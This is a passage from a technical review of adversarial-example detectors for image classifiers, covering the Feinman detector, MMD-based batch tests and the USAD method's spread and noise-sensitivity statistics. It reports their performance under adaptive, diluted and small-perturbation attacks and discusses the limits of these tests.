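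The warning about MNIST comes from a detector that checked for unusual weight on an image's least important principal components, the directions in which natural images vary least. Carlini and Wagner found that it worked on MNIST because those components mostly represent border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits, and attacks had made some of them slightly grey. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images.

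The next table applies the main recommendations to the detector that Feinman and colleagues proposed.

| Recommendation | 2017 evaluation |
|---|---|
| Strong attacks | Mostly met: BIM and the $L_0$ version of C&W, besides FGSM and JSMA |
| Adaptive attack | Not met: the reported ROC-AUCs are for attacks that ignore the detector |
| Detection rate at a low false positive rate | Partly met: ROC curves, but no stated rate |
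| More than MNIST | Met: also CIFAR-10 and SVHN, though all three contain small images |
| Released code | Partly met: the repository lacks the C&W attack and the detector for all attacks together |

Feinman and colleagues also counted noisy images as negatives, which neither list of recommendations requires and many later evaluations omit, so their testing was fairly careful for its time. But they did not run an adaptive test, and that omission matters more than the rest of the table because a detector can satisfy every other item and still fail against an informed attacker.

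Even a good adaptive test gives only an upper limit on robustness. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Judging a batch of queries

A detector can also examine many inputs together. The operator keeps a reference set of clean images and tests whether a batch of recent queries could have come from the same distribution. Tramèr's reduction doesn't directly apply, because it assumes the detector accepts or rejects each input separately.

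A detector can combine evidence across a batch of images when the evidence from one image is too weak to use. Suppose a score is normally distributed and attacks raise its average by half a standard deviation. At a false positive rate of 5%, a detector that scores one image at a time catches only 13% of attacks. A detector that averages the scores of 50 images flags 97% of batches when all 50 are adversarial, but only 17% when 10 are.

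Most batch detectors have used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarities within and between the two sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are clean images, $y$ and $y'$ are queries, and $k$ is a kernel. With a Gaussian kernel on activations, the last expectation is the average kernel density of the queries, computed over all classes. MMD therefore extends the density score to whole batches.

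Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues proposed an MMD test for adversarial inputs in 2017. Carlini and Wagner found that it failed to detect C&W attacks on MNIST with batches of 100 images, and on CIFAR-10 even with all 10,000 test images. Later versions compare activations from the classifier and do much better.

*USAD*, from June 2026, replaces MMD with two statistics. The first compares how widely the clean images and the batch of queries spread in activation space. With a Gaussian kernel, a set's spread is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of its images, and the statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads. If the average similarity is 0.3 among clean images and 0.5 among queries, the spreads are 0.7 and 0.5, and the statistic is 0.04.

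The second statistic measures sensitivity to noise. The detector adds random noise to each image 200 times and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting activations. It then uses an MMD to compare the matrices of the queries with those of the clean images. Monte Carlo dropout also measures instability, but it disturbs the network instead of the image.

*USAD* combines the vector of statistics $T$ into $T^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}T$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the statistics over pairs of clean batches. This gives less weight to a statistic that varies a lot without any attack, and avoids counting the same evidence twice.

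A permutation test sets the threshold. The detector pools the reference images and the queries, splits them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic. It repeats the split many times and raises an alarm if the original statistic exceeds 95% of the recomputed values. If the queries are clean and come from the same distribution as the reference set, the false alarm rate is at most 5% per batch.

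### USAD under adaptive attack

The main experiment used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and PGD with a limit of 4/255. The adaptive version of the attack raised the classification loss while lowering the statistic under test. The table gives the test's power, the share of adversarial batches it flags.

| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | unaware | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
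| Spread | adaptive | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.614 |
| Noise sensitivity | unaware | 0.486 | 0.828 | 1.000 |
| Noise sensitivity | adaptive | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.914 |
| Both | unaware | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Both | adaptive | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

With ten images, spread perfectly detected the attack made without knowledge of the detector, but it lost most of its power once the attacker adapted. Noise sensitivity was weaker at first but lost much less power. *USAD* suggests that an attacker can easily restore a normal spread but has more difficulty making an input stable under noise while keeping the wrong label.

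The combined test held up far better than either statistic alone. This may be because the two goals conflict or because the combined statistic is simply harder to optimise, but the experiment doesn't show which.

The claim in *USAD* that the method "remains robust" to adaptive attack is too strong. A second adaptive test used a C&W attack with an average $L_2$ distortion of only 0.072, and the combined test flagged 44.8% of batches of 50 images. PFD, a recent detector that scores images one at a time, caught none. The attack ran for only 200 steps and gave the detector's loss a fixed weight, so an attacker who ran it longer or tuned the weight might do better.

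Smaller changes are also harder to detect when the attacker is unaware of the detector. When the change to each pixel was limited to 1/255, a test using spread alone flagged 79% of batches of 50 FGSM images but only 26% of AutoAttack batches of the same size.

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, offer a theoretical reason why batch detectors might resist adaptive attacks. For a classifier with error rate $R_C$ on clean data, they prove that the error rate on adversarial data satisfies

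$$R_A \le R_C + d_1,$$

where $d_1$ is the $L^1$ divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. If the clean error rate is 5% and $d_1$ is 0.1, the attacker can cause errors on at most 15% of inputs. Making adversarial data look more like clean data therefore limits the damage.

The bound is correct, but it gives no guarantee for a detector that measures something other than $d_1$. Suppose an attacker gives cat photographs the activations of natural dog photographs, and vice versa. The classifier mislabels every image, yet a batch with equal numbers of each has the same distribution of activations as a natural one, so the spread statistic cannot detect the attack at any batch size. Noise sensitivity might, because it also depends on how the activations change near each image. *USAD* proves that its test's power approaches 1 as batches grow, but the proofs assume that the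 attack changes at least one of the two quantities the test measures.

### Diluted attacks and single inputs

An attacker can hide a few adversarial inputs among clean ones. The table shows how often the tests flagged batches of 50 images under the unaware PGD attack at 4/255.

| Adversarial share | Spread | Noise sensitivity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 80% | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 |
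| 60% | 1.000 | 0.356 | 1.000 |
| 40% | 0.998 | 0.142 | 0.900 |
| 20% | 0.778 | 0.066 | 0.350 |
| 0% | 0.060 | 0.056 | 0.038 |

The combination did worse than spread alone against a diluted attack, because noise sensitivity hardly responds to one. An operator who chose spread for this reason would lose the combination's protection against adaptive attackers. The experiment did not test an attacker who both dilutes and adapts.

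Larger batches help only up to a point. With a limit of 8/255 and 10% of queries adversarial, the combined test's power rose from 0.650 for 50 queries to 0.961 for 1,000. With 2% adversarial, it rose only from 0.050 to 0.111. According to *USAD*, halving the adversarial share requires an effective sample size about four times as large. The effective sample size is $nm/(n+m)$ for $n$ reference images and $m$ queries. With 100 reference images, going from 50 to 1,000 queries raises the effective sample size only from 33 to 91, so the operator would have to enlarge the reference set too.

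When one image in a batch of 50 (2%) is adversarial, the test flags the batch no more often than it flags a clean one. Batch detection therefore suits operators facing a sustained attack, but it offers almost no protection against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

An alarm also doesn't identify the adversarial inputs or prove that there are any. When *USAD* tested batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of natural images similar to CIFAR-10, spread flagged 9.75% of them and noise sensitivity 7.77%, instead of the intended 5%. When the thresholds were raised until only 1% of these batches caused an alarm, more than 99% of the unaware PGD batches were still detected, but setting thresholds this way requires the operator to anticipate what kind of harmless change will occur.

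If a flagged batch of 50 images contains 10 adversarial ones, discarding the batch also loses 40 clean images. *USAD* proposes ranking the images by how much each contributes to the alarm, or passing the batch to a detector that examines images one at a time. The ranking has no guarantee for individual images, and the second detector faces the difficulty that Tramèr described. Zhang and colleagues instead pass the flagged batch through a network trained to remove adversarial changes, then classify the result. This keeps the clean images, but the system again has to label adversarial inputs correctly, which detection was meant to make unnecessary.
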